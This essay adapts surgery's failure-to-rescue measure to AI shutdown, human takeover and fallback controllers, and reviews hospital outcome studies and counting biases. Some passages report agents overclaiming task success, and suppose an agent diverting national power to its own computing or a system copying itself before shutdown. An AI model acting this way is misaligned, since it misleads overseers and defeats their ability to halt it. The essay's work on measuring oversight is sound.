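# Failure to rescue in AI systems: measuring how often shutdown, human takeover and fallback controllers fail once something has gone wrong

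## Complication rates and rescue rates in surgery

Failure to rescue, a measure of hospital quality, is the share of patients who die among those who develop a complication after surgery, such as pneumonia, sepsis or a heart attack. Health researchers report it alongside the complication rate to distinguish how often patients develop complications from how often patients with complications die.

The same separation makes sense for AI systems. When a self-driving car, a robot or a software agent gets into trouble, its operators depend on a shutdown switch, a person who takes over, or a simpler backup controller. Engineers can count how often trouble arises and, separately, how often the rescue fails. AI evaluators do not seem to have adopted the term "failure to rescue", so applying the measure to AI is still a proposal. Surgeons have used it for more than thirty years, and their results do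 not all agree.

### The three rates

Silber and colleagues introduced the measure in 1992, in a study of 5,972 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The patients had come in for one of two common operations, removal of the gall bladder or removal of prostate tissue through the urethra. The researchers calculated three rates:

- the death rate: deaths divided by all patients;
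- the complication rate: patients with a complication divided by all patients;
- the failure-to-rescue rate: deaths among patients with a complication, divided by the number of patients with a complication.

If every death follows a complication, the death rate is the complication rate multiplied by the failure-to-rescue rate. A hospital where 20% of patients have complications and 10% of those die has a death rate of 2%, as does a hospital where 10% have complications and 20% of those die. The death rate alone does not show that the first hospital has a problem in the operating theatre and the second has one on the wards.

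Some patients die with no complication on record, and then the sum needs a second term:

death rate = C × F + (1 − C) × U

Here C is the complication rate, F is the failure-to-rescue rate, and U is the death rate among patients without a complication. In planned surgery, U can be close to zero. In *Association between surgical volumes and postoperative outcomes after gastric cancer resection* (2026), 117 of the 118 deaths followed a major complication. Among accident victims, U is far from zero, which causes difficulties later.

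Silber and colleagues then looked for what predicted each rate. Complications were associated mainly with patient characteristics. Failure to rescue was associated more with hospital characteristics, and less with how ill patients were on admission. The death rate reflects both complications and failure to rescue, so it depended on both patient and hospital characteristics.

That evidence comes from only two operations, but a larger 1997 study by Silber and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It ranked 142 hospitals on the outcomes of 74,647 general surgery patients. The rankings by death rate and by failure-to-rescue rate had a correlation of 0.90, partly because the numerators of the two rates are largely the same deaths. The correlation between the complication and failure-to-rescue rankings is more informative. It was −0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a hospital's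 complication rate was almost no help in predicting how well its staff rescued patients who had complications.

Two hospitals can have the same adjusted death rate even though one has more complications. *Failure to Rescue 30-Day Mortality (risk adjusted)* is the measure's developers' submission to the National Quality Forum, the US body that endorses quality measures. It argues that if complications come mostly from the patient's own condition, a patient may well choose the hospital with more of them, because its staff reached the same death rate with sicker people.

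The argument depends heavily on that "if", which does not always hold, because poor surgical technique also causes complications. Mauler-Wittwer and Noble (2022), in *Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions*, describe a Michigan study in which ten surgeons graded videos of 20 colleagues performing a gastric bypass, without knowing whom they were watching. The complication rate was 14.5% for patients of the lowest-graded quarter of surgeons and 5.2% for patients of the highest-graded quarter.

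### The same complications, twice the deaths

The best-known evidence comes from Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009), who studied 84,730 patients after general and vascular surgery in the United States. They ranked hospitals by risk-adjusted death rate and split them into five groups. Death rates were 3.5% in the best group and 6.9% in the worst. Major complication rates were similar, at 16.2% in the best group and 18.2% in the worst. With minor complications included, the rate was slightly lower in the worst group (24.6%) than in the best (26.9%). But among patients with a major complication, 12.5% died in the best group and 21.4% in the worst. The two groups did similar mixes of operations, as NEJM Clinician pointed out, so harder surgery is not an obvious explanation.

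If 167 of every 1,000 patients had a major complication at both kinds of hospital, a figure between the two actual rates, about 36 of them would die at the worst hospitals and about 21 at the best. Matching the best hospitals at rescue would therefore save 15 lives per 1,000 operations at the worst. To save as many through prevention alone, the worst hospitals would have to cut major complications by two-fifths, from 167 to about 98.

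Rescue from major complications is still not the whole story. The best and worst groups were 34 deaths per 1,000 patients apart. With each group's own complication rate put in, deaths after a major complication come to roughly 20 and 39 per 1,000, which accounts for 19 of the 34. The other 15 or so must have been patients with lesser complications, or with none on record. (Risk adjustment makes this sum approximate.)

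The same team found the pattern again in Medicare patients having one of six major operations. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* (Vetter, Goeddel and colleagues, 2013) reports that complication rates were 36.4% at the worst hospitals and 32.7% at the best, while failure-to-rescue rates were 16.7% at the worst and 6.8% at the best.

Both studies are weakened by sorting hospitals by deaths. Something that leads to death was bound to differ between the groups, and an ordinary hospital could land in the worst group through bad luck. A later study, *Hospital Volume and Failure to Rescue With High-risk Surgery* (Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick, 2011), avoided this by sorting hospitals by how many operations they did. It covered 37,865 Medicare patients who had part or all of the stomach, pancreas or oesophagus removed because of cancer. At the least busy fifth of hospitals, 42.7% of patients had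 major complications, compared with 38.9% at the busiest fifth. Among patients with major complications, 30.3% died at the least busy hospitals and 13.1% at the busiest.

Overall complication rates were similar partly because differences in individual complications cancelled out. Bleeding and wound infections were more common at the busy hospitals, though a smaller share of the affected patients died there. Lung failure and kidney failure, the deadliest of the eight complications that Ghaferi and colleagues counted, were about twice as common at the quiet hospitals. Some of the gap in rescue rates therefore arose because patients at the quiet hospitals had deadlier complications. That cannot explain the whole gap, because for each of the eight complications, patients who had it were more likely to die at a quiet hospital.

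The contrast is even starker in *Influence of Failure to Rescue on Mortality After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (2025), which covers 61,804 patients who received a new heart valve through a catheter at 429 sites. The team had to abandon the catheter and open the chest in 0.4% of cases at the third of sites with the lowest mortality and in 0.6% at the third with the highest. When this happened, 23.7% of the patients died at the low-mortality sites and 60.8% at the high-mortality sites.

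### Recognise, relay, react

The usual explanation of what better hospitals do divides rescue into three steps. Burke, Downey and Almoudaris (2022), in *Failure to Rescue Deteriorating Patients*, searched the literature on improving rescue, read 52 articles in full and sorted them under "recognize, relay, and react". Somebody has to notice that the patient is getting worse, the news has to reach people who can treat the problem, and those people have to do the right thing in time.

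A rescue fails if any one step fails, so a hospital can be good at each step and still lose patients. If each of the three steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 27% of rescues would fail.

Patients on general wards tend to deteriorate for hours before the crisis, as Vetter and colleagues note, so there is usually time to recognise the problem. It gets missed because nobody is looking or nobody adds up the signs. Many hospitals therefore use early warning scores. Nurses record signs such as pulse, breathing and blood pressure, and a clinician must come and see the patient if a reading is outside set limits. For the second step, reporting the problem, *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient* gives the example of SBAR, a fixed order: situation, background, assessment, recommendation. *The Emerging Role of “Failure to Rescue” as the Primary Quality Metric* describes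 a full escalation as telling a senior clinician, moving the patient to intensive care if necessary, running tests to find the cause and calling in the relevant specialist.

Researchers have studied staffing most closely. Aiken and colleagues linked a survey of 10,184 nurses to the records of 232,342 surgical patients to see whether failure to rescue rose with the number of patients per nurse. According to the submission to the National Quality Forum, Aiken's group later concluded that failure-to-rescue rates would be decidedly lower if nurses had lighter workloads and more of them held a bachelor's degree. Raising the share of nurses with that degree from 20% to 60% would be associated with 14.2 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with complications. Teaching hospitals also do better. In Medicare data on about two million surgical admissions, the odds of failure to rescue were 14% lower at hospitals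 with many trainee doctors per bed than at hospitals with none.

These are correlations between hospitals, and hospitals with plenty of well-trained nurses are likely to have other advantages, so they don't show whether hiring nurses, buying equipment or running drills would do the most good. Ghaferi and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that the literature offered hospitals very little they could act on. More recent reviews have not settled this. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer* (2025) draws on 52 studies and links better rescue to high-volume centres, structured escalation, and communication and teamwork. However, few of those studies measured teamwork, and the reviewers did not formally assess bias.

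### The evidence from trauma care

For planned surgery, the common summary is that good and bad hospitals have similar complication rates but differ in how often they rescue patients who develop complications. This summary fits accident victims less well.

Abe, Komori and colleagues (2020), in *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, analysed 184,214 injured patients at 151 Japanese hospitals, leaving out anyone who died within 48 hours. At high-mortality hospitals, 14.2% of patients had complications, compared with 11.2% at low-mortality hospitals. The failure-to-rescue rate was 13.6%, compared with 7.4%. Among patients with no recorded complication, 3.6% died, compared with 1.9%. Patients at the high-mortality hospitals were, if anything, slightly less badly injured, so injury severity does not explain these differences.

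In the Japanese data, about 19 patients per 1,000 at high-mortality hospitals died after a complication, and 31 died with no complication on record. At low-mortality hospitals, the figures were 8 and 17. More than half of the difference in mortality therefore came from deaths that a failure-to-rescue rate does not count.

Other trauma studies found instead that major complications were about equally common at hospitals with better and worse outcomes. *Variation in hospital complication rates and failure-to-rescue for trauma patients* (Glance, Dick and colleagues, 2011) used 54,713 American records and found major complications in 5.9% of patients at low-mortality hospitals and 5.5% at high-mortality ones, but rescue was much better at the low-mortality hospitals. *Failure to rescue in trauma* (Sangji, Gerhardinger and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern at 34 centres in Michigan. About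 6% of patients had major complications in both the best and the worst group, while failure to rescue was 13.8% in the best and 23.4% in the worst. The gap came from patients who lived past the first 48 hours. The groups did not differ reliably before then, presumably because many early deaths come from the injury itself and ward staff could not have prevented them.

Sangji and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to poor records. The Michigan registry, which outside auditors check every year, showed a major complication for 39% of the patients who died, compared with 22% in the data Glance and colleagues used. If staff don't record complications, any comparison of complication rates will be unreliable, even if everyone agreed on which complications should count.

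This warning is fair, but it does not settle the disagreement. The poorly recorded American data led to the same conclusion as the audited Michigan data. The Japanese data led to the opposite conclusion, even though the registry recorded a complication for about 35% of deaths, close to the Michigan figure. However, the registry also counted minor complications. Differences in patients, health systems or inclusion rules could each explain the disagreement.

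Rescue was worse at the high-mortality hospitals in all of these studies. However, the finding that complication rates hardly differ between hospitals does not carry over from planned surgery. A hospital with poor rescue may also have more patients who need it, and the only way to find out is to count both complications and failed rescues. Even these counts miss some deaths. In the audited Michigan registry, 61% of the patients who died had no major complication on record, so the failure-to-rescue rate did not include them.

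## What counts as a failed rescue in an AI system

To calculate a failure-to-rescue rate, a hospital needs to know whether each patient had a complication and whether the patient died. Complications are hard to track in trauma registries. For AI systems, the outcome is hard to define as well, because they have no common equivalent of death. A delivery robot can run someone over, and an agent that handles refunds can pay the wrong customer. Whoever measures the rescues has to decide which of these outcomes count as failed rescues.

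An AI version of the measure is still a proposal. The closest published measure is in *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025), which simulates AI agents working on a database. Its "Recovery Success Rate" is the number of failures followed by recovery, divided by the number of failures. One minus this rate is close to a failure-to-rescue rate. But the formula counts failures that a person or another system fixed together with those the agent recovered from on its own, and these need to be separated.

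### The five parts of the definition

For an AI system, the failure-to-rescue rate would be the share of triggering failures that end in a defined bad outcome within a set time. An evaluator would have to fix five things before seeing any results:

- the triggering failure: the event that puts the system in trouble and calls for rescue;
- the rescue mechanism: the shutdown switch, human takeover or fallback controller under test;
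- the time allowed, counted from the triggering failure;
- the safe state: a condition in which operators can leave the system, for as long as the definition requires, without further harm;
- the bad outcome, which takes the place of death.

The rule for spotting a triggering failure should not depend on how the run ended. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gives a usable rule for agents that edit software. It defines the "first symptom" as the first step after the agent's first edit whose output contains an explicit sign of failure, such as an error trace or a failing test. Anyone can apply this rule to a log, though it will miss failures that produce no error message.

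A triggering failure also doesn't always lead to a bad outcome. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with various hazards added. When the hazard was a fault, the models mishandled it in about half of the runs, but some of those tasks still succeeded. For example, an agent might repeat a command without checking whether the first attempt had worked, and the app might reject the duplicate.

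Many agents retry failed steps by themselves, so the evaluator has to define what counts as part of the rescue mechanism. Retries that would still happen with the mechanism switched off are part of the system itself. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the retries help, then the retries are the mechanism, and the evaluator has to compare the agent with one that doesn't retry.

Surgery has already had trouble with the time allowed. According to Tokareva and Romano (2025), in *Failure to Rescue*, US hospitals differ widely in how early they discharge patients to other facilities, which could bias comparisons under an older version of the measure. The revised version counts every death within 30 days of the operation. An AI evaluator who stops recording as soon as the shutdown command goes through makes a similar mistake. Most AI systems have no operation to count from, so the clock should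 start at the triggering failure. Starting it at the alarm would excuse slow detection. The right length depends on the system: seconds may be enough for a car's emergency stop, while a water supply needs days. (How late a rescue can start and still work is a separate quantity, the recoverability horizon.)

The most useful starting point for defining the safe state is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report on AI safety research by Critch and Krueger (2020). They treat shutdown as a kind of handoff, because it would be dangerous for a system to simply stop controlling a moving car or an aircraft. They suggest that shutting down safely would mean "entering a state from which a human controller can proceed safely".

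The EU's AI Act requires that people can halt high-risk systems "in a safe state". But the legal scholar Perez (2026) complains in *The Law of Stop* that the Act doesn't specify what counts as a safe state. The ARCHES definition at least suggests testing whether a person put at the controls can carry on. For early prototypes, Critch and Krueger propose using another AI system in place of the person.

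The test depends on who takes over. An alert driver may cope with a system state that a drowsy one can't, and a method for handing a car to its driver might not work for handing an air traffic system to a room of controllers, who have to coordinate with each other. An evaluator should therefore specify who takes over as well as the state of the system.

Finally, someone other than the agent has to check for the bad outcome. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, agents overclaimed success in 27.4% of runs on tasks without an added hazard and in 39.8% of runs on tasks that included a fault. An evaluator who relied on the agents' own reports would record far too many rescues.

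### Detection, decision, action and holding

A rescue can fail at any of four stages: detecting the failure, deciding to respond, carrying out the response, and then holding the system in the safe state. The first three roughly match the surgeons' "recognise, relay and react". Surgery has less need for a separate holding stage because its 30-day death count already includes patients who improve at first but die within that period.

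Perez describes a case of failure at each stage. Detection failed at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, even though the high-pressure alarms sounded, because the operators put them down to a familiar problem with condensate. The escaping gas killed four workers. Decision often fails when pilots make an unstable approach to a runway. The rules require them to abandon the landing, but they do so only about 3% of the time. For action, Perez gives the hypothetical case of an agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, so the trades have gone through by the time the owner reaches for the off switch. The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, described below, was a failure to hold.

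Suppose that each stage works 95% of the time, given that the one before it has worked. The chance that all four work is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Out of 1,000 triggering failures, 50 go undetected. In about 48 more, nobody decides to respond. The response itself fails in about 45, and in about 43 the system reaches the safe state but then leaves it. Multiplying the rates doesn't require the stages to be independent, because each 95% applies only to cases that passed the earlier stages.

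A flawless off switch would improve only the action stage, and would raise the total from 81% to 86%. To get the whole chain to 95%, each stage would have to work about 98.7% of the time. This is worth remembering when a company reports that its shutdown command works. If engineers press the button in a test and watch the system stop, they have measured one stage out of four. (Safety engineers have their own measure of how often a standby device fails when something calls on it, the probability of failure on demand.)

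### Rescued, or recovered anyway

Not all of the 19% of rescues that break down will end badly, because some systems recover without help. For example, an agent might hit an error, try again and succeed. The failure-to-rescue rate counts such a case as a success for the mechanism, just as it credits hospitals for patients who would have survived under almost anyone's care.

The paired rescue rate leaves these cases out. It covers only the runs that fail without the mechanism, and gives the share of them that succeed when the evaluator repeats the same run with the mechanism in place. The two rates can rank systems in opposite orders, as with these two imaginary fleets of delivery robots, each with remote operators who can take over:

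| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Triggering failures | 200 | 200 |
| Would recover unaided | 60 | 140 |
| Would fail unaided | 140 | 60 |
| Saved by the operators | 70 | 6 |
| Bad outcomes | 70 | 54 |
| Failure-to-rescue rate | 35% | 27% |
| Paired rescue rate | 50% | 10% |

Fleet B has the better failure-to-rescue rate, although its operators achieve very little. Its robots mostly sort themselves out. Someone standing in the robots' way should prefer Fleet B, since fewer of its failures end badly. A company deciding whether to keep paying the operators needs the paired rate. (The table assumes that operators never spoil a trip that would have recovered, which is generous.)

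Calculating a paired rescue rate requires running the same case twice from the same moment, which is impossible with a hospital patient but often possible with software. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with AI agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. They restored each of 62 failed runs to an earlier step, had another model replace one of the agent's actions, and then let the agent carry on alone. As a control, they restarted the run from the same step with the agent's original action.

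The control is necessary because AI agents behave a little differently each time. Restarting failed runs from a random step, with nothing changed, led to success 27.7% of the time. Without a control, an evaluator would credit a mechanism that does nothing with rescuing more than a quarter of those runs.

The best model in the study, Grok 4.7, chose replacement actions that led to success 55.8% of the time. This was 51.3 points above the control, so the agent would have recovered unaided from the steps Grok chose only about 4.5% of the time. Chance recovery accounted for much less of the success at these steps than at random ones. If no replacement caused a failure where the agent would otherwise have succeeded, the paired rescue rate is about 54%, which is 51.3 divided by the 95.5% of continuations that would have failed.

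These failures were unusually hard to recover from, however, because Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent succeeded in at most one of five restarts from an early step. Among ordinary failures, more agents would presumably recover on their own, which would widen the gap between the raw and the paired figures.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) uses a similar quantity, called "recovery rate". In a pilot on 50 tasks, the model Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time without intervention, and intervening rescued an estimated 12% of the failing runs. This is a poor result, but an agent left alone would also have had a high failure-to-rescue rate on these tasks, so seeing how little the intervention added requires comparing the same tasks with and without it.

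### Failure frequency, uptime and interventions

Companies are more likely to publish other numbers than a rescue rate, but none of them can replace it. One is failure frequency, the number of triggering failures divided by the number of runs. It is 2% for both imaginary fleets, and would still be 2% if every failure ended in disaster.

Uptime, the share of time that a system is running, can be higher for a system that handles trouble worse. A robot that stops whenever it gets into trouble has lower uptime than one that keeps going and damages things.

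The number of human interventions depends on how often trouble arises and how readily people step in. Perez recounts a case from a station near Boston in February 2026, where a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. This would count as one intervention, the same as a rescue in the first ten seconds.

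### Hard cases

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above Lac-Mégantic. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up the pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, and the air brakes began to lose pressure. Just before 1 a.m. the train started to roll. It derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

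If the triggering failure was the locomotive fire, then detection, decision and action all went well. An evaluator who stopped checking once the fire was out would have recorded a successful rescue, but the rescue failed because the train didn't stay in place. In dealing with the fire, the firefighters had unknowingly removed the protection against the train moving. A definition of the safe state therefore has to include how long the state must last, and the evaluator has to check for new dangers as well as the original one. By the ARCHES standard, the train was in a safe state only if a crew arriving the next morning would still have found it there. Canadian and US regulators likewise responded with emergency orders on how to secure a train after it has stopped.

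Perez points out that an agent's scheduled tasks and the instructions it has already sent may carry on after it has halted. Critch and Krueger worry about a more extreme version, in which a powerful system starts copies of itself before its operators shut it down.

An agent that calls for help but doesn't recover its task is harder to classify. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) tested two AI models on twelve simulated healthcare jobs, such as registering emergency patients, and added more and more problems. At the hardest stage, 88 of 120 action plans left the core of the task for a human to complete.

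Whether those handoffs count as failed rescues depends on the bad outcome. If it is harm to the patient, handing over may have been the right response. If it is an unfinished task, the agent has failed to recover, but a person might still rescue the task. In both cases, asking for help completes only the detection and decision steps. The rescue succeeds if someone takes over in time and can carry on from where the agent stopped. The models in this study only wrote plans, and no real staff responded to them, so the results can't show how often the handoffs would have worked. The plans do give some hints about the quality of the handoffs. In one, the agent took a patient's name verbally and stored it locally for the person taking over. But at the most difficult stage, only 34 of the 120 plans stated a limit on what the agent could do, which the next person would presumably want to know.

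Not every request for help should count as a handoff, either. At the middle level of difficulty, 111 of 120 plans included a request for human support, but only 54 depended on a human to complete the core of the task.

The last case is a stop that protects people but loses the service. If a self-driving taxi pulls over safely and strands its passengers, most people would call that a successful rescue. Perez describes a harder case, in which an AI agent controlling a country's energy allocation diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Operators halt the agent, but the plants need days to return to capacity, and the population has no other supply.

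One solution is to report separate failure-to-rescue rates for injury and loss of service. The taxi then does well on the first and badly on the second, and readers can decide how much they care about a lost trip. With the water supply, the two outcomes don't stay separate, because losing the service will injure people once the stored water runs out. An evaluator who checked an hour after the halt would find no injuries. For a service that people can't do without, the time allowed has to run until the service is restored or replaced.

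## How the choice of cases distorts a rescue rate

A failure-to-rescue rate can mislead even when all five parts of its definition are settled, because it depends on which failures are counted. Suppose an AI system fails seriously in 20 of 1,000 runs. The rescue mechanism saves ten of those 20 runs and the other ten end in disaster, so the true failure-to-rescue rate is 50%. The table shows the rate an evaluator would report for the same 1,000 runs after various counting errors.

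| Error in the count | Failures counted | Disasters counted | Failure-to-rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| The monitor misses eight of the disasters | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| The alarm also goes off for 80 harmless events | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| The evaluator stops watching before four of the disasters unfold | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Operators report only two of the ten rescues | 12 | 10 | 83% |

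Surgeons have met versions of all these errors except, perhaps, the last.

### Which complications count

Silber's original measure uses a long list of complications. Needleman and colleagues later cut it to six that depend heavily on nursing: pneumonia, shock, gastrointestinal bleeding, cardiac arrest, sepsis and blood clots in the deep veins. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) then added kidney failure and adjusted some of the definitions, aiming at deaths that staff could probably have prevented. (AHRQ's list still has six entries, because it treats shock and cardiac arrest as one.)

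The National Quality Forum's *Measure Evaluation 4.1* (2009), a submission for the in-hospital version of Silber's measure, compares the lists on the same 403,679 Medicare patients. By the long list, 46.8% of them had a complication, compared with 10.8% by the nursing list and 9.7% by AHRQ's list. The long list covered 95% of the patients who died, the nursing list 51% and AHRQ's list 58.5%.

The choice of list changes the failure-to-rescue rate even when the patients and their care are identical. Switching from the long list to the nursing list keeps 54% of the deaths but only 23% of the patients, so the rate becomes about 2.3 times as high. The same calculation for AHRQ's list gives a rate about three times as high as the long list's. These rates count only deaths that followed a listed complication.

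Published rates vary even more. *Use of failure-to-rescue to identify international variation in postoperative care* (2017) covered 44,814 patients having planned surgery in 27 countries, and 2.8% of those with complications died in hospital. *Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation* (Peacock, Yanni and colleagues, 2021) found a rate of 24.3% in England. Much of that gap must come from differences between the patients, since 16% of all patients in the English study died, compared with 0.5% in the international study.

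A fairer comparison comes from a study of planned surgery in Australia, *Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications, Failure-to-Rescue* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2014), which analysed 4.4 million admissions to public hospitals in New South Wales. Only 0.6% of these ended in death within 30 days, but the failure-to-rescue rate was 14.1%, five times the international figure. The Australian study used AHRQ's six complications, which occurred in 1.4% of admissions, whereas the international study found complications in 17% of patients. The choice of list probably explains most of the difference, though the hospitals and their record-keeping differed too. Using the short list also excluded most deaths from the Australian rate, which included 8,446 deaths, while 26,729 patients died within 30 days of admission.

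Some researchers write their own lists of complications. In *Variation in cancer surgical outcomes associated with physician and nurse staffing*, Yasunaga, Hashimoto and colleagues (2012) dropped complications that are rare in general and chest surgery, such as gangrene, and got a failure-to-rescue rate of 11.9% for Japanese cancer patients. They say the choice of complications is still controversial.

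Silber, Romano and colleagues compared the definitions in 2007 and concluded that the original, which Silber had invented, was the most reliable and valid. Its reliability was still low. When the researchers split the data in half, the correlation between hospitals' results in the two halves was only 0.31. Another drawback of the long list is that it brings the measure close to a plain death rate. The failure-to-rescue rate and the death rate rank two randomly chosen hospitals in the same order 92% of the time. A short list at least concentrates on deaths that staff had a good chance of preventing.

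An evaluator of AI agents also has to choose which failures to count. The same agent will have a lower failure-to-rescue rate if every error message counts as a triggering failure than if only deleted data and misdirected payments do. A short list of failures suits a test of one mechanism, such as whether a car's emergency stop works when a sensor fails, but it leaves out failures that the emergency stop wasn't built for, which also matter to passengers. Either a short or a long list is defensible, but comparing two companies' rates makes little sense if they used different lists.

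### Failures that nobody recorded

In the English bowel surgery audit, 172 of the 1,029 patients who died had no recorded complication. Peacock and colleagues offer two explanations. These deaths may have been unavoidable, in which case excluding them makes failure to rescue a better measure of preventable deaths. Alternatively, the patients may have had complications that staff didn't record clearly or the hospital's coders missed. In that case, the rate omits some of the worst failures, including the deaths of any patients whose decline nobody noticed.

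Silber's original measure is based on the second view. It adds deaths with no recorded complication to both the numerator and the denominator, on the assumption that something must have gone wrong first. In the English audit, this gives 1,029 deaths among 3,705 patients, or 27.8% instead of 24.3%.

For an AI system, the counterpart is a failure that no monitor noticed. In the table, a monitor that misses eight disasters lowers the failure-to-rescue rate from 50% to 17%, so a company could improve its score by installing a worse monitor. Silber's rule corrects this by counting the eight missed disasters in both the numerator and the denominator, which returns the rate to 10 out of 20.

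The correction is exact here only because every missed failure ended badly. If the monitor had also missed eight failures from which the agent recovered, the true rate would be 10 out of 28, or 36%, but Silber's rule would still give 50%. For a safety measure, overestimating the failure-to-rescue rate is preferable to underestimating it. The rule also requires someone to find the disasters independently of the monitor, through customer complaints, damage reports or a check of the accounts.

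### Harmless events in the denominator

Now suppose that engineers make the alarm more sensitive. It still goes off for the 20 serious failures, but also for 80 harmless events, such as a slow response from a website that would have cleared up by itself. The evaluator counts all 80 as successful rescues because no harm followed. The failure-to-rescue rate falls from 50% (10 out of 20) to 10% (10 out of 100), and the company can announce this as an improvement even though the same ten disasters happened.

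A more sensitive alarm may still be worth having if it warns operators earlier, but then the number of disasters should fall, and it hasn't fallen here.

Hospitals can produce the same effect unintentionally. PSNet, AHRQ's patient safety website, explains that some hospitals document complications more diligently than others, so judging hospitals by their complication rates may reward poor records. It suggests that failure to rescue is less vulnerable to this problem. That would be true if hospitals overlooked mild and fatal complications equally often, but they seem more likely to overlook mild ones. Suppose two hospitals each have ten deaths after complications. One records 100 patients with complications, while the other also counts every minor wound infection and records 200. Their failure-to-rescue rates are 10% and 5%, so the hospital with fuller records looks twice as good at rescue.

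In the English audit, 9.6% of patients with a wound infection died, compared with 51% of those who had a stroke, so a rescue rate could depend heavily on which complications are counted. These figures also cast doubt on the National Quality Forum submission's claim that patients with complications are "more uniformly ill" and so need less adjustment for severity, which the next section covers.

The paired rescue rate is much harder to inflate in this way because its denominator excludes the 80 harmless events, which would have turned out fine anyway. But it requires repeating runs, which evaluators can rarely do once a system is in use.

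### Late disasters and unreported rescues

Ending follow-up early misses disasters that happen later, just as counting only deaths in hospital misses patients who die after an early discharge. Ou and colleagues avoided this problem for overall mortality by counting deaths within 30 days, but for the failure-to-rescue rate they counted only deaths in hospital.

The New South Wales study also excluded patients who were transferred to another acute hospital. This may help explain why smaller hospitals there had failure-to-rescue rates 22% to 43% lower than the large teaching hospitals, after adjustment, whereas in American Medicare data the teaching hospitals did better. If small hospitals send their sickest patients elsewhere, those patients are not counted in the small hospitals' rates. An AI agent that passes its worst cases to a person would likewise look better than it is if the evaluator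 stopped tracking those cases at the handover.

Recent failures cause a similar problem. If a company calculates its failure-to-rescue rate on the last day of the month, a failure from the day before has had only one day to end badly. The evaluator should wait until the time allowed has run out for every failure in the count. Leaving out only the undecided cases would make the rate too high, because a disaster can be counted as soon as it happens, but a rescue can't be confirmed until the full period has passed.

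Starting the count late can distort a rescue rate just as much. In the Japanese trauma study, Abe and colleagues left out patients who died within 48 hours. An AI evaluator who counts only failures that lasted long enough for an operator to respond will miss the fastest ones, which a slow rescue mechanism is least able to stop.

Unreported rescues raise the failure-to-rescue rate. A hospital keeps a record of every patient, whether or not the patient needed rescuing, but an engineer who stops a misbehaving agent before it does any harm may have no reason to write anything down. If ten incidents end in disaster and ten in rescue, the true rate is 50%, but it rises to 83% if operators report every disaster and only two of the rescues. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database probably overstate the rate because successful rescues seldom make the news. A company choosing which cases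 to publish has an incentive to leave out disasters instead. If it published all ten rescues but only five of the disasters, its rate would be 33%.

### Looking only at runs that failed

Even a complete and accurate count can give the wrong impression. Suppose a system has 100 triggering failures in 1,000 runs. Eighty are mild, and four of those end badly. Twenty are severe, and ten of those end badly. The failure-to-rescue rate is 14%.

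Engineers then fix the bug behind 60 of the mild failures, three of which would have ended badly. That leaves 40 failures and 11 bad outcomes, so the failure-to-rescue rate almost doubles, to 27.5%, even though the system is safer and the rescue mechanism works just as well as before.

This is a form of selection bias. The rate covers only runs in which something went wrong, and the engineers' work changed which runs those were. Assigning tasks at random doesn't remove the bias. If a careful agent and a careless one are given the same mixture of tasks, the careful agent makes mistakes only on the hard tasks, where rescue is difficult. The careless agent also makes mistakes on easy tasks, where rescue is simple, so it may well have the better failure-to-rescue rate.

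The same bias affects any rescue mechanism that can act before the triggering failure. A remote operator who heads off the easy problems early will be left with the hard ones, and will look bad next to a colleague who waits. A fair test assigns the mechanism at the moment of failure, when it can no longer influence which runs get that far. (A later section describes how researchers do this by branching a run.)

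The same objection applies to hospital comparisons. The Michigan videos suggest that skilled surgeons might prevent the milder complications. If they do, their hospitals will have fewer but sicker patients to rescue, and their failure-to-rescue rates will make them look worse at rescue than they are.

### The official US measure

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has replaced one of its US hospital measures, "Death Among Surgical Inpatients with Serious Treatable Complications", with a 30-day death rate among surgical patients with complications (CMS, *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting (IQR) Program*, 2024). The change took effect in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, and the first results cover July 2023 to June 2025.

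Julia Venanzi, who leads the programme, explained what CMS wanted to improve in CMS's *FY 2025 IPPS/LTCH PPS Proposed Rule Overview for Hospital Quality Programs* (2024). The new measure:

- counts deaths within 30 days of the first operation, wherever the patient dies;
- covers only general, vascular and orthopaedic surgery;
- leaves out patients whose complication came before the operation, but accepts a wider range of complications, including heart attack and stroke;
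- adds patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare.

According to a flow chart by the consultancy Norwood (2026), the list has 30 categories of diagnosis and five of procedure, and the measure excludes patients admitted from a hospice and those with a do-not-resuscitate order on admission. With this list, CMS has moved back towards Silber's long one.

These rules deal with early discharge and with complications that patients already had when the surgical team took over, but other problems remain. A death still counts only if a complication was documented, and when the list of qualifying complications is long, diligent record-keepers can add many mild ones. The 30 days run from the operation, so a patient whose complication begins on day 25 is followed for only five more days.

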